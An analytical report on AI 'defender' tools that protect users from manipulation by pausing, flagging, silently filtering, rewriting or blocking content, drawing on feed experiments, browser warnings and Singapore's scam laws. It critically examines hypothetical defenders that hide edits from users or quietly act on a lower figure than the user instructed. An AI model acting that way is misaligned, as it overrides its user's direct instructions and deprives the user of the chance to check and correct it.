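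Android and the banks intervene at a few dangerous moments, but Forethought has sketched an assistant, called a "guardian angel", that could intervene at any time. It would run alongside a person's email, chats and documents and warn them when they were about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to their stated values. It would also look for signs that they were rushed or tired.

Depending on how severe the problem is, the proposed tool might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give a detailed warning. It could also alert someone the user trusts, if the user had chosen that option. It would offer one-click alternatives, such as postponing the decision or getting a second opinion. One suggested first product is a guard for heated emails, which could propose a calmer version or schedule a second look after a cooling-off period.

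Friction and delay are meant to help users make decisions they will later endorse. This approach is close to the endorsement account of judgment and has the same difficulty, because the assistant has to guess what the user will think. An assistant that reads a person's moods and messages would also be a powerful tool for a manipulator who got control of it. Forethought suggests keeping the data on the user's device where possible, and expects that such an assistant would need to be very reliable before people would tolerate it.

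Forethought wants these tools to empower people by informing them and helping them act as they want. It contrasts them with "fallen angels", close relatives that constrain or manipulate people's choices. An assistant that offers to hold an angry email until morning empowers the user, while one that refuses to send it before then constrains them. A lock that the user set up last month is harder to classify, because it constrains them tonight but on their own instructions, and without it they might not be able to act as they want.

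### When a delay becomes a refusal

A delay that outlasts a real deadline has the same effect as a block. UK banks must cover interest and late-payment charges that result from a delay, but the FCA says they don't have to cover wider losses, such as those from an investment the customer couldn't make in time. The customer therefore bears the largest cost of a false alarm.

Even a few real deadlines can change whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose an hour's wait prevents 40 units of harm when an offer is manipulative and usually causes 1 unit when it is honest. As with the flag in the earlier calculation, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of manipulation is above about 2.4 percent. If 1 in 20 honest offers expires during the hour, causing 50 units of harm, the average harm from delaying an honest offer rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 units, and the threshold rises to 3.45/43.45,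 or about 8 percent. A defender could lower the threshold again if it could confirm real deadlines from the prospectus and let those purchases through.

A delay that applies to everyone can change how honest sellers behave, which a single user's defender can't do. If the law required every investment above $5,000 to wait overnight, a fund that wanted customers would keep its offers open until morning.

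Repeated steps can also amount to a refusal. Frontier Economics heard of payments through other companies' apps that required customers to go through 6 to 16 screens. At a hypothetical dropout rate of 2 percent per screen, 11 percent of customers would be gone after 6 screens and 28 percent after 16, even if no screen blocked a payment. One company reported that the share of payments completed fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank made customers use a card reader for their first payment to a merchant.

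People who abandon a payment because of added friction haven't necessarily reconsidered it. Those who carry on may learn to press "continue" without reading the warnings. Axiom Economics recommends fewer warnings, aimed at riskier payments, partly for this reason.

Delays also burden some people more than others. A survey by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, PSR (2025), found that consumers would accept slightly slower payments for safety, but what feels slight depends on the person. A one-hour wait is trivial for someone at a desk, but a nurse whose break ends in 20 minutes has to try again after the shift. Businesses worry about delays because a late payment can hold up wages or a property purchase, though larger firms can agree with their bank to opt out of the UK delay rule. A consumer group told Frontier Economics that frozen accounts and delays did particular harm to a customer with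 very limited mobility who depended on online banking.

Targeting can concentrate this burden on certain groups. One payment firm said it focused its checks on older customers with large balances who weren't good with technology. These customers may face more scams, but they may also have the most trouble with a restart, a fingerprint check or a phone queue. A phone line staffed by people who can quickly release legitimate payments would help them more than a shorter delay for everyone.

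### A short pause compared with a bare flag

A 30-second pause with no explanation and a flag reading "possible pressure tactic" have the same answers to three of the five questions about an intervention. Both leave the broker's message on the screen, both let the user see that the defender has intervened, and neither gives a reason the user can check.

The pause takes longer to override than the flag, which the user can dismiss at once. But the flag presents an accusation the user can't assess. The pause contains no claim to dispute, and after 30 seconds the user is as free to buy the fund as before.

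Finally, flags and pauses can differ in whose standard applies. A flag always conveys the defender's view of the broker, while a pause that follows a fixed rule conveys no opinion. On the reasons account, the pause is therefore less intrusive than the flag, although the usual order from warnings to blocking treats it as more intrusive.

That advantage disappears if the pause appears only when the defender is suspicious. Users would soon learn that the grey button signals suspicion, and the pause would then act as a flag as well as a delay. To stay neutral, the defender has to delay honest purchases too. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, pausing every message would delay all 980 honest ones, while pausing only those the detector flagged would delay 49 of them.

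How much a delay inconveniences people depends on how often they do the thing being delayed. Few people invest $10,000 more than once or twice a year, so an overnight wait on every such purchase would be a minor inconvenience and wouldn't single anyone out for suspicion. A pause on every everyday message would quickly become unbearable, so an occasional flag that users can check is better for messages.

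## Filtering, demoting or rewriting without notice

Silent filtering removes, demotes or rewrites part of what the user would have seen, without the user knowing. It is very convenient because it requires nothing from the user, whereas a pause makes them wait and a flag gives them something to read. But it is also very hard to challenge, because the user is unaware of the change.

### What the user loses in each case

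Suppose the broker writes, "This fund has returned 9 percent a year for three years. The offer closes tonight. I'd hate for you to miss out."

To remove content, the defender splits the message into sentences, scores each one for manipulation, deletes those above a threshold and joins the rest. The user reads only the sentence about returns.

Demotion works only when there are several items to rank. If the pitch arrives in an inbox with 60 other messages, the defender scores them all and moves the pitch from first place to fiftieth. The pitch is unchanged, but the user may stop reading before reaching it.

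To rewrite the message, the defender asks a language model for a version without the manipulation. The user might then read, "This fund has returned 9 percent a year for three years. Let me know if you'd like to invest."

| Operation | What the user can't notice | What they can't question | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | That the broker set a deadline | Whether the deadline is real | Nothing, unless the defender keeps the original |
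| Demoting | That the pitch would have come first | Why other messages came before it | They can scroll down to the pitch, but have no reason to |
| Rewriting | That the broker applied pressure | Whether the new wording is faithful | Nothing, unless the defender keeps the original |

Rewriting also makes the broker look better. After a month of edited messages, the user may think the broker is patient and fair, and so trust them more on the phone, where the defender can't edit anything. If the defender had flagged the same messages instead, the user would have learned that the broker was neither patient nor fair.

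The edits can also make the conversation confusing. If the user says they'll think about it over the weekend, the broker may reply, "But I told you it closes tonight." Deleting or demoting the pitch also doesn't reveal the 1.8 percent fee, which the broker never mentioned.

### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

The best evidence on silent demotion comes from social media. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment on X that *Science* published in November 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days with a browser extension that changed nothing for the first three days.

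After that, the extension intercepted posts before they appeared on screen. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their original feeds.

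A post's drop was its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 fell 150 places. The median participant, who saw 94 posts a day, would probably never have reached it. Participants in the demotion group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Demoting hostile posts made these feelings 2.1 degrees warmer, and adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 2 degrees, so the true effects could be close to zero. Participants whose feeds demoted hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

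Participants had agreed to take part and knew they had installed an extension, but the researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience, 73 percent of those with demoted posts said they had noticed nothing, as did 76 percent of their control group, whose feeds had not changed. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, says the team was concerned about censorship, so it removed no posts.

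The experiment shows that silent demotion can change how people feel, but it is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the classifier would count opposition to cooperation between parties against a post even if the post gave reasons a reader could assess. The extension also worked in the other direction, so whoever controls such a tool can use it to make people more hostile.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, each participant saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. Some only changed the order of posts, while others replaced political posts or added news. Participants didn't know which version they had.

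On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The two most successful versions were one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that inserted news from credible sources.

The new feeds also made people's reported experiences on social media slightly worse. Most of the decline came from the added news and from a version that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suspect these versions displaced posts people valued. Those participants could tell they were enjoying the site less, but they could not trace this to a missing post from a friend.

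A defender's supporters could reply that somebody always chooses the order of a feed. X had ranked the posts for its own purposes before the extension changed anything, so demoting a post doesn't take the choice of order away from the user. This reply is fair for social media feeds, where the user is probably better off with a ranking system that works for them, but it's less convincing for private messages, which usually appear in the order people sent them.

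### How people react to hidden demotion

People often don't know that software chooses what they see. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (2018) cites an earlier study in which 62.5 percent of the Facebook users interviewed were unaware of the feed's algorithm and believed they saw every post from their friends and the pages they followed. According to *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), users reacted with surprise and sometimes anger when researchers showed them the missing posts.

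Once people know that demotion happens, they start to suspect it often. Reducing someone's visibility without telling them is popularly called "shadow banning". *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey of how people concluded that they had been shadow banned. The most common basis was a drop in likes and other engagement (44 percent), followed by checking from a second account whether their posts were visible (42 percent). A drop in engagement is poor evidence, because it can also mean that the posts were uninteresting.

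Platforms have often denied demoting posts without notice, and users can't easily check. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) points out that this secrecy leads to accusations of bias and censorship. It also lists motives for demotion that range from reducing spam to penalising posts that link to a competitor. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart.

A defender that filters silently would raise the same doubts in private life. If a friend doesn't answer an invitation, the user may wonder whether the friend is busy or the defender has hidden the reply. Even a defender that never hides a friend's messages would leave this doubt in place if it said nothing about what it filters.

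### Rewriting a text to resist persuasion

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIES, a system that rewrites persuasive text. One language model checks the text for 23 tactics, such as appeals to fear, false choices and slogans. A second model receives the text and a list of the tactics found, with instructions to correct the problems, keep all the original information and return only the new text, without explanation.

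In the fund example, those instructions conflict. "The offer closes tonight" is both a pressure tactic and information. If the rewriter keeps the sentence, the user still faces a false deadline, and if it drops the sentence, it fails to keep all the information. The rewriter would need to know whether the deadline is real, which it can't determine from the text.

The detector was also unreliable. It usually did well on appeals to authority and fear, but several models scored below 0.2 out of 1 on red herrings, which distract from the subject, and on attacks on someone's reputation. A rewriter relying on this detector could tone down a frightening but accurate warning and leave a distraction untouched.

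Volkova and colleagues used other software to score the rewritten texts on qualities such as sentiment, emotion and moral language, but didn't test them on human readers. The results show that rewriting changes a text, but not that it makes anyone harder to manipulate.

The system calls this process "inoculation", after William McGuire's 1960s theory that people become better at resisting strong persuasive attacks after meeting a weakened one along with a warning and a rebuttal. Rewriting might help an organisation make its own statements harder to twist, but silently rewriting incoming messages would deprive users of the practice that inoculation depends on, because they would see neither the attack nor a warning.

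The original wording is also evidence about the sender. A user who reads "closes tonight" can check the deadline, find that it is false and stop trusting the broker. If a user's frightened sister writes that their father must see a doctor today, a calmer version might keep every fact but lose the tone that would prompt the user to call her back at once. Volkova and colleagues warn that their own approach could suppress legitimate dissent.

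### The case for filtering silently

The best argument for acting without notice is that people have little attention to spare. The extension in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day. If each had come with a notice that took five seconds to read, participants would have spent about seven minutes a day reading notices, or a sixth of their time on X. Christiano expects the problem to grow. He imagines a future in which nobody who published an email address could look at every message they received, so automated systems would have to read most messages first.

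Spam filters suggest that people will accept intervention without notice. Few users want a notice for every fake lottery win, and most would complain if the filter stopped working. But this precedent supports filters that users know about and can inspect more than it supports edits that leave no trace. A spam filter usually puts messages in a folder the user can open, and a user who finds a real invoice there can mark it as safe. People also broadly agree on what spam is, and they seldom have a relationship with the sender. In the fund example, however, the user chose to talk to the broker, and people disagree about whether "closing soon" is manipulative.

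A notice can also expose the user to the manipulation. If the AI writes "I removed a claim that this offer closes tonight", the user still learns of the deadline. "One sentence hidden" avoids that, although some users will be curious enough to open the hidden text. If a former partner sends a cruel message, even knowing that it arrived may hurt. Filtering without notice makes the most sense in that case, provided that the user asked for it and the message contains no threat they need to act on.

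Another argument is that notices help manipulators. A broker who learns which sentence the defender removed can reword it in the next draft. Evidence from social media shows that what senders learn affects their behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes a Facebook study in which the platform either removed rule-breaking comments and told their authors, or hid them without telling anyone. Removal made authors less likely to post similar comments later, while hiding had no significant effect. In the paper's own two trials, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, filtering also changed what people saw but not how they behaved.

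An honest seller might learn from a notice to stop inventing deadlines, while a dishonest one might learn to evade the filter. That is a reason to decide carefully what to tell the sender, but it doesn't justify hiding edits from the user, because the defender can tell the user without telling the sender.

### What filters could do to moral discussion

Wei Dai's objection concerns what happens when everyone has such a filter. Suppose that each person's defender predicts what their acquaintances would naturally say, including how they would naturally change their minds, and treats surprising remarks as signs that a manipulator is working through the speaker. Someone thinks hard about a moral question, reaches an unexpected conclusion and wants to discuss it with Christiano. Before they send the message, their own AI warns them that it will make Christiano's AI more suspicious of them and more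 likely to block them.

Some people will then keep the thought to themselves. In Dai's view, humanity's moral progress would come to depend more on the filters' model of natural opinion than on what people think. The mistake could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a better model might look like an attacker trying to weaken the filter, and people could no longer work together to correct it.

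This could reinforce itself. Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 people would voice an unusual moral view, and warnings persuade half of them to stay silent. If developers retrain the filter on what people say, the view appears half as common and therefore more suspicious. Stronger warnings might then reduce the number who voice it from 20 to 10. A filter trained on ordinary European opinion in 1700 could well have treated the case against slavery this way.

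TikTok offers a partial parallel. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* reports that creators who believe the platform buries certain subjects change what they post to test and evade the suspected penalty. They adapt even though they can't confirm that the penalty exists. But they are trying to reach an audience, and someone talking to a friend might worry less about triggering a filter.

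Christiano again proposed judging a message by its effects rather than its speaker, so an unusual argument would be suspect only if it was likely to lead the listener into a mistake. When a message would cause a false belief, he thought the ideal response was to explain the possible error. The listener can see that explanation, and others can still defend the argument, so his reply supports adding context or a counter-argument more than silent filtering.

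He also described how a defender could let a message through unchanged and discount its influence. Suppose the user planned to put $2,000 into the expensive fund, and after the pitch wants to put in $7,000. If the defender expected the pitch to add $5,000 whether or not the fund was any good, it learns nothing new from the change about what the user would want on reflection. It could keep acting as if the figure were $2,000, and the broker would gain nothing. But a defender that did this without telling the user would be ignoring a direct instruction. Christiano noted that an AI deferring to its user would be quite different from one only treating the user's judgment as evidence.

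Effects are harder to judge in moral discussion because, as Dai had argued, the defender may not know which conclusions are mistakes. Christiano conceded that in the case Dai raised, his own proposal would look much like the filter Dai had described. He hoped people could put off the hardest moral questions until a dangerous period of rapid technological change was over, but worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them.

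The reply therefore reduces the pressure to sound normal without removing it. The remaining pressure is more dangerous when a defender hides strange arguments without notice, because nobody knows to object. If the defender instead shows such an argument with a warning, some readers will decide that the warning is wrong and say so.

### Counts, logs and personal settings

A defender could edit messages without alerting users at the time and still give them some oversight. The simplest way is to show a total, such as "The filter made 12 edits this week." This reminds users that the filter is running but doesn't let them judge whether its edits were right. A count on the message itself means the filtering is no longer silent, but it is more useful, because a user who sees "1 edit" beside the broker's pitch knows not to treat the pitch as complete.

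A log that keeps the originals lets users check the defender's work by reading a sample. In the earlier example, the detector marked 67 of 1,000 messages, and 49 of those were honest. If a defender hid all 67 and the user opened ten at random, about seven would be honest, and the user would know that the filter was much too strict. This works better for whole messages than for edits to a single sentence, because the user has to judge each edit in context.

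A log can come too late, like the weekly list of removed closing dates. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events slightly to the right, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

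The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. Participants also knew which feed they were using. Still, the result suggests that turning off a filter may not undo its effects.

Personal settings let users influence a filter before it acts. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that learns what each user finds hateful from the comments they flag. It keeps a separate threshold for each of ten qualities, such as insult and violence. One language model chooses up to three "experts" to assess a comment, another can imitate the user when the experts disagree, and a final one decides whether to hide the comment.

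The researchers tested PRISM on comments that 100 people had already rated. It scored 81.5 out of 100 for matching each person's ratings, compared with 61.8 for a single filter applied to everyone. It hid 750 of the 752 comments that people had rated as hateful, but also 311 of the 950 they had rated as neutral, or about one in three. Gajewska and colleagues accept this because they think seeing hateful comments usually hurts more than missing harmless ones. That may be right for hate speech, but losing a third of harmless investment offers or messages from relatives would be intolerable, and users of a silent filter would not know that anything was missing.

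The way PRISM learns could make this worse. Suppose it handled sales pressure in the same way, and a user with 20 ratings had a threshold of 0.6. If they flagged a message that scored 0.4, the threshold would move 26 percent of the way towards it:

0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.55

The threshold rises again only if the user sees a message that scores above 0.65 and leaves it unflagged, but the filter now hides most of those messages. Some would still get through, because the final decision depends on several qualities at once, but the filter could easily become stricter over time without the user wanting it to. A log with a "this was fine" button would help correct that, as would occasionally showing a message the filter would normally hide.

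Manipulation is also harder to flag than hate speech. People usually know when a comment has insulted them, but few participants in the e-book experiment noticed the concealed steering. A filter that learns from its user's flags will therefore learn least about the manipulation that works best on that user.

Gajewska and colleagues also worry that the people who suffer the most abuse would have to read it to train their filters. They suggest that platforms keep enforcing basic standards and let users subscribe to filter profiles from organisations they trust. A user could likewise subscribe to a consumer group's rules on sales pressure. The group would then make most of the decisions, but users could compare its record with those of other groups and unsubscribe.

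Written settings make flags unnecessary. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But more choice and explanation don't always help. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes feeds that users design themselves, cites research showing that transparency can overwhelm people, create misplaced trust or help others game the system.

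People can also feel in control when they aren't. *Progressive Disclosure* cites a study in which users were more satisfied with their feeds when they had controls that did nothing. Developers therefore can't use user satisfaction to show that settings restore judgment. A better check is to change a setting and see whether different messages get through. If a user turns off "remove closing dates" and the broker's next pitch still has no closing date, the user should be able to find out whether the broker or the defender left it out.

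## Blocking content or actions in advance

A defender can block a single message, everything from one sender, or something the user is about to do. In the fund example, it could block the broker's pitch, block all of the broker's messages, or stop the $10,000 from leaving the user's account. Users can get past only some of these blocks.

| What the block stops | Users can override it | Users can't override it |
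|---|---|---|
| A message or page | A browser warning with a link to continue | A website under a government blocking order |
| A sender | A phone setting that rejects all overseas calls | A police order that shuts down a scammer's phone line |
| The user's own action | Savings the user has locked against online transfers | A police order that freezes the user's bank account |

Blocking the broker takes only one decision, while screening the broker's messages takes a new decision for each message. But blocking is riskier, because if the broker is honest, the user loses every later message, including any that would have shown the defender that the block was a mistake.

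### Browser warnings

The best-measured block that people can override is the full-page warning a web browser shows when someone follows a link to a site that may install harmful software (malware) or that imitates a real site to steal passwords (phishing). According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the browser regularly downloads a list of dangerous sites from Google. When the user tries to open one, the browser checks that it is still listed, then shows the warning in place of the page. The user can leave or click through to the site.

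Browsers show an error page that users cannot bypass when an attack is certain, but let users continue when the detection might be wrong. *APOLLO* (2024) describes a similar rule for phishing emails, in which a message with a 60 to 95 percent chance of being phishing reaches the reader with a warning, and the reader decides what to do. Both rules reserve the firmest block for the most certain cases, which is consistent with the earlier threshold calculation.

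Akhawe and Felt analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013. Users clicked through between 9 and 23 percent of the phishing and malware warnings, depending on the browser and the type of threat. Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so the block protected most users, and most of those who continued were taking a real risk.

Design seemed to make a large difference to how often users ignored another kind of warning, which appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the connection, but it is often a badly configured server. Users clicked through 33.0 percent of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome. Getting past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also remembered each exception, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. The two browsers may also have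 had different kinds of users, so the number of clicks required may not fully explain the gap.

Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that the new version raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points, mainly by making the safe choice more prominent. They also tried to help people understand the warning better, but failed. An override button therefore doesn't guarantee that people use their own judgment, because a warning's design can get more of them to obey without helping them understand why.

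*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) describes a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning. Those who ignored it did so for various reasons that depended on the situation. No single failure explained most cases, not even habituation, which older research had blamed.

Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that users consistently heeded Chrome's malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but reacted unpredictably to warnings about sites they had visited before. Users may likewise resist a block on a broker they have chatted with for months.

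*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a three-month workplace trial that Abbasi, Dobolyi, Vance and Zahedi published in 2021. A model predicted how susceptible employees were to phishing sites, and these predictions guided the warnings. Among 1,218 employees, those who received the guided warnings made three to six times fewer transactions on phishing sites than the comparison groups.

### Scam calls and fraudulent websites

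Automated systems also block calls and websites across whole countries, but published error rates are scarce. In Singapore, phone companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The brief does not report how many of those calls were legitimate. If even 0.1 percent were, the companies would have blocked more than 70,000 legitimate calls.

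Singapore's government has an AI classifier that analyses more than 600,000 websites a day. In September 2026, the minister Goh Pei Ming presented a bill allowing a computer program to issue website-blocking orders in high-confidence cases. Goh (2026) promised in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that people would assess the less certain cases and audit the blocked sites. Site owners can ask an officer to reconsider, then appeal to a tribunal made up of a judge or magistrate.

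Goh argued that the existing orders were accurate because police had issued more than 70,000 of them in 2026 and received only six requests for reconsideration. But the error rate could be much higher than this complaint rate. If only one in 200 owners of wrongly blocked sites complained, six requests would mean 1,200 mistakes, or 1.7 percent of the total. The true figure may be far smaller, and the promised audits could establish it. When asked, Goh said the government would consider publishing performance figures for the program.

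### Singapore's Protection from Scams Act

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 1, 2025, lets police freeze the bank accounts of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists on paying.

In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025), the minister who introduced the bill, explained why the government wanted this power. Sun said that victims had willingly sent 94 percent of the money lost to scams in the first nine months of 2024. Banks and police could warn these people but had no legal power to stop them. One 64-year-old woman sent money for about two years to a man who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. By the time her family and the police convinced her that it was a scam, she had lost about S$400,000.

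The text of the law, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), sets two conditions for a "restriction order":

1. An officer must have reason to believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit.
2. The order must be necessary to protect the person, taking into account how long officers, relatives and others need to reduce the risk.

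The government says it will use orders only as a last resort, after persuasion has failed. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, must approve each one.

An order stops all transfers, withdrawals and new credit at the banks it names. It lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. They can also cancel it early. The account holder can apply to the police for access to money to live on.

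Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, who can decide them on documents alone. The Commissioner's decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The person with the frozen account can therefore appeal only within the police, while the owner of a blocked website can take the case to a judge.

Sun expected police to issue five to ten orders a month, but they issued 18 in the first year. The country's losses from scams fell by 17.9 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Such a small number of orders can explain little of that drop, and Sun had warned that the law might not greatly reduce total losses.

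*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026) gives more detail on the first 12 orders. By mid-February 2026, police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum six months, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had approved every request. The two orders that ran to the maximum suggest that six months of persuasion can fail, though Shanmugam doesn't report what those two people did next.

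The freeze also blocks much more than transfers to a suspected scammer. The account holder needs police permission even to pay rent from a frozen account. Banks told the government that exempting regular bill payments would require major changes to their systems, and in 2026 the government decided not to make the exemption a priority. Orders also cover joint accounts, so a spouse who has never spoken to the scammer may have to apply for access.

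### The debate in Parliament

Sun's main argument was that scams also hurt people other than the victim. Families lose savings they were counting on, and they or the state may have to support the victim. About 90 percent of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals, some because they had watched a relative lose money. Singapore Law Watch's *How did Spore end up needing nanny laws to save scam victims* quotes the sociologist Tan Ern Ser, who compared the law to "a rescue operation".

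Two opposition members supported the bill overall but voiced concerns. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) argued that people have a right to decide how to use their own money, and proposed letting them opt out. They would have to do so in person and attend counselling, and the opt-out would take effect only after 30 days. Poa also worried that a romance-scam victim might become desperate if police stopped them from helping someone they loved, and wanted officers to consult a social worker before issuing an order.

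Lim (2025), in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, asked whether someone who has seen the evidence and truly wants to go ahead is still being cheated. Even experts fall for scams, so Lim doubted that police could always recognise one in advance. Lim also feared that freezing a person's transactions might only delay the payment, and suggested letting people opt out ahead of time or choose a trusted friend or relative, rather than the police, to impose the freeze.

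Sun declined to allow an opt-out, saying the orders were temporary and a last resort. After the final extension, Sun said, "the responsibility must lie with the individual." Sun also rejected mandatory consultation with a social worker because it could cause delays while money was leaving the account, but said victims could ask for emotional support.

Poa's 30-day wait would stop a scammer who is in a hurry. It would do less against someone like the supposed oil-rig worker, who had two years and could have asked the victim to opt out early on. An opt-out made before the first contact would be better evidence of what the person wants, but officials often couldn't tell when that contact took place.

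### Soft and hard paternalism

The debate is partly about whether these payments are truly voluntary. Mill's example of an unsafe bridge is useful here. A bystander may seize someone about to cross only if the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought a competent adult in a fit state to reflect should be warned and then allowed to decide.

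In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a general theory. Under soft paternalism, others may stop someone from harming themselves only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows them to stop a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. Coercion, manipulation, false beliefs and strong passing emotions can reduce it. He also required a choice to be more voluntary when it was more dangerous or harder to undo, so a transfer of life savings would have to meet a higher standard than a S$50 purchase.

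Manipulation doesn't always make a choice involuntary. The woman in Sun's example wanted to help the man she expected to marry. But she was mistaken about the whole point of the payment, and she presumably didn't want to give S$400,000 to a stranger who was lying to her, just as Mill's walker doesn't want to fall into the river.

The fund case is less clear. If the broker says only, "I'd hate for you to miss out," the user may feel hurried but still knows what they are buying. Treating that purchase as involuntary would let a defender block a lot of ordinary shopping. Even the false deadline changes only the date for someone who was going to buy the fund next week anyway, though it makes the choice much less voluntary for someone who buys solely because of it.

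The defender can often find out which it is by telling the user that the deadline is false. If there is time for that, soft paternalism favours adding context over blocking. The Singapore law deals with the harder case of someone who has heard the warning and doesn't believe it. Nobody has hidden the truth from them, but they still have the false belief that made the choice involuntary.

Other victims half believe the warning. Some keep paying even after they begin to suspect that something is wrong, according to Abdul Muhaimin in *Speech by Abdul Muhaimin on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters*. A person who thinks their partner is probably a fraud and sends S$500 anyway may be taking a gamble they understand, or may be unable to accept that the money they sent earlier is gone. Feinberg's theory would allow pausing the payment to find out which.

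The Singapore law doesn't quite follow that theory. Officers can extend an order if they need more time to reduce the risk of a scam, whether or not the person's choice is voluntary. Suppose the woman came to accept that the man was probably lying and still wanted to pay. Under soft paternalism, the police would have to lift the order. The law would let them extend it until the 180 days ran out, but doing so would be hard paternalism.

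### When disagreement counts as evidence

Sun told Parliament that police consider whether the victim "continues to believe the scammer" when deciding whether to issue an order. Continued belief is good evidence that the person will keep paying, but it doesn't show that the other party is a scammer, because someone with a genuine partner would also keep believing in them.

Trying persuasion first can make the intervener wrong about a larger share of the people who still disagree. Suppose police speak to 100 people about suspicious payments, of whom 90 are paying scammers and 10 are helping genuine partners. If the police convince 80 of the 90 and none of the 10, then 20 people still disagree. The police are right about only half of them, compared with 90 percent of the original group.

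These numbers are invented, and people with genuine partners can often prove it, which would remove them from the group. But the example shows why evidence of a scam has to come from something other than the person's refusal to accept that they are being scammed. A link between the receiving account and earlier scams would be much better evidence.

Scammers make this harder by coaching their victims. Goh told Parliament that some had taught victims what to say to bank staff, which gives police a reason to distrust a calm, plausible explanation. If they also take an angry reply as a sign of infatuation, nothing the person says can help. The law's wording is unfortunate here because it calls everyone under an order a "scam victim", including people who appeal on the grounds that they aren't one.

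The appeal process is a partial remedy because people can submit proof that the other party is legitimate. An AI defender could similarly state in advance what would lift a block. For the fund, it might ask for a prospectus that confirms the closing date. If the user provides one but the defender keeps the block because a manipulated person would also be keen to provide one, it has made the mistake that Bye and Kuhlmann warned about.

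### How a block can protect judgment

A block can also leave people better able to judge for themselves. The woman in Sun's example eventually recognised the scam. If police had frozen her account in the first few months, she might have reached the same conclusion with most of her savings intact. A payment to a scammer is usually final, whereas a temporary freeze gives her time to reconsider. Her savings also mattered for later choices, such as where to live or when to retire.

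Blocking the sender could also help, by stopping new pressure while the user thinks. Singapore's orders apply only to banks, so the scammer can keep calling while the police and family try to convince the victim that it is a scam.

A block protects judgment in this way only if it ends, the user knows about it, and the user has access to the evidence on both sides. A permanent, secret block on the broker would also prevent a bad purchase, but the user would have nothing to reconsider.

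### Blocks people choose for themselves

In his discussion with Dai, Christiano compared manipulative messages to bullets. He argued that attackers usually can't force information in front of someone, just as they usually can't shoot people going about their lives. Modern societies control dangerous physical objects and hold people liable for harm, yet few would say that everyone lives in a protective bubble. Christiano expects people to protect their attention in a similar way, so they could avoid hostile messages without cutting themselves off from the world.

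The comparison strongly supports letting people refuse messages, since a stranger has no right to their attention. It is a weaker guide to which messages a defender should refuse, because bullets harm almost everyone they hit, while many unexpected messages are harmless and a few are valuable. It also doesn't justify Singapore's orders, because those victims want to hear from the scammer.

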